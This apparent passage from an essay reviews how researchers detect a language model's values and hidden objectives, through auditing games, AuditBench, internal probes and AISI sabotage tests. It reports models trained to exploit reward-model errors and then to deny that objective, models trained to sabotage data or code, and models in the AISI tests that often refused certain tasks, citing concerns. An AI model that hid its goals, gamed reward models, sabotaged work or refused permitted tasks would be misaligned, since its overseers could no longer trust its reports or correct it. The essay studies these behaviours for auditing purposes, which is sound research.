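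Values in the ordinary sense fall between these cases. They are general, like the tendencies Betley studied, but they come from long and varied training rather than brief training on a single tendency. We also ask about values mainly to learn what will happen when they conflict with something else, which requires the more detailed knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

### Models with a known objective

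We can't easily check whether a model has reported its values correctly, because nobody has an independent list of them. One solution is to give a model a specific objective and then compare its reports with that objective.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment of this kind. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies during training. The team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught a version of Claude that reward models really make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that they were supposed to earn high scores, so the team concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting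 high scores from reward models. This objective is close to what I have called a held value, because it guided the model in cases that the training had not covered.

At first, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. This was accurate, and the objective was probably part of why it said so. The team then trained it not to admit this. When someone asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. This training left the objective unchanged but made the model's denials much weaker evidence of what it wanted. A model may therefore state values its developers approve of while acting on others.

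Such experiments can measure how often a model *without* a value claims to have it, a figure I had to invent in the earlier likelihood example. They can also test other methods of finding a model's objective. In this case, four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth was the only one without access to the training data, and that access proved crucial. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

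*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Many of these models also readily admitted their behaviour until the researchers trained them not to. The researchers take these admissions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviour. That is plausible for models trained on examples of the behaviour. But other models were trained on documents that described it, so they could have been repeating what they had read. The models trained on descriptions admitted their behaviour more, which is consistent with this explanation.

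An automated investigator identified the models' hidden behaviour in about 36% of its attempts when it could only chat with them, and in 58% when it also had the most helpful additional tool. It did well with behaviours such as flattery, which appear in ordinary replies whatever the model says about itself. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also provides a copy of the model from the original experiment, so outside researchers can test their own methods on it.

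### Reading preferences from a model's internals

Researchers can also look for a model's values in its internal activity, without asking it to describe itself. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task based on the choices. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity when it read a task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

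The probe might have picked up something that only correlates with preference, such as the topic, so the researchers tested it on topics it hadn't seen. It did only slightly worse. In Gemma, they also strengthened the pattern the probe had found for one task in a pair and weakened it for the other. The model chose a given task about 99% of the time when this favoured it, and about 1% of the time when it favoured the other task. A random pattern had no effect. So the pattern seems to influence the model's choices, whereas what the model says about its preferences may not.

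However, the pattern seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the same probe gave harmful tasks higher scores than harmless ones. The researchers found no clear sign of preferences that all the characters shared, so a developer who reads an assistant's preferences this way may not learn what the model will favour in another role.

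Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral categories from psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in 14 models. They report that the models distinguish these categories in much the way people do, and that changing the corresponding activity changes the models' moral answers. But the match with people is far from complete. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether probes could recover how people had sorted cases into ten finer categories. The best model's activity accounted for only 26% of the variation.

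### What a readable representation doesn't show

A successful probe shows that the model contains some information, but it may not be the information the researchers think it is. Researchers often train probes to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, as in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). Such a probe could succeed by detecting words that are common in moral writing. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that high accuracy may reflect surface features of this kind.

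Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this directly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". An internal component that affects the answer might respond to the moral content, to any request for a judgement, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, and similar pairs that differed in prudence, manners, design or reasoning. They showed each pair with and without "morally", and used 227 pairs whose categories human annotators had confirmed.

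In all 14 models, the components that affected moral answers had much the same effect on judgements about rudeness or risk, so they belong to a general system for evaluating things. Moral judgements depend partly on these components, since removing them reduced the difference between judgements of acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39% in a separate set of moral scenarios. Another set of internal features had seemed specific to morality in a comparison with neutral text, but they responded mostly to the word "morally".

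The models could nevertheless tell a moral question from one about manners. When asked what kind of matter a phrase raised, they favoured the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. Yet removing a pattern that carried this information weakened the preference for the morally better option by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A model can therefore represent this distinction clearly but make little use of it when it makes a moral judgement.

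A moral representation can affect a model's verdicts without being a value the model holds, just as a good liar has to represent what would mislead people without valuing honesty. To show that the model holds the value, researchers would also have to show that the representation guides its conduct in other tasks, as Gilg's team began to do for choices between tasks.

Anthropic's experiment with the known objective shows how easily such evidence can mislead. One team found the incriminating training documents by looking at which internal features were active when the model read a sentence about AI systems with concerning behaviour. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked equally well, so what had seemed to be a secret extracted from the model could be found without looking inside it. In another case, the internal evidence did add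 something. Features connected with reward models' errors were active while the model was writing a recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause it to include chocolate. A search of the training data for similar recipes would not have revealed that connection.

### What assessments use besides a model's word

Developers and government testers also put models in situations where they could misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the UK institute tested three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The institute tested whether the models would secretly sabotage safety research that might restrict future models. It found no sabotage, but two of the models often refused certain tasks, citing their concerns.

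AISI made its simulation realistic enough that models couldn't reliably tell ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. But when asked, they could still recognise the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. AISI adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. The absence of sabotage is better evidence than a promise not to commit it, but how much better depends on how often a willing model would have committed sabotage in these tests.

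Anthropic has begun to study that question for its own audits. In 2026 it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and gave them to investigators in another blind test. This applies Chadwick's check to the audit, because the researchers know the fault is present and can see whether the investigators report it. Anthropic did not train these models to hide what they were doing, so investigators who catch them could still miss a model that hides its sabotage.
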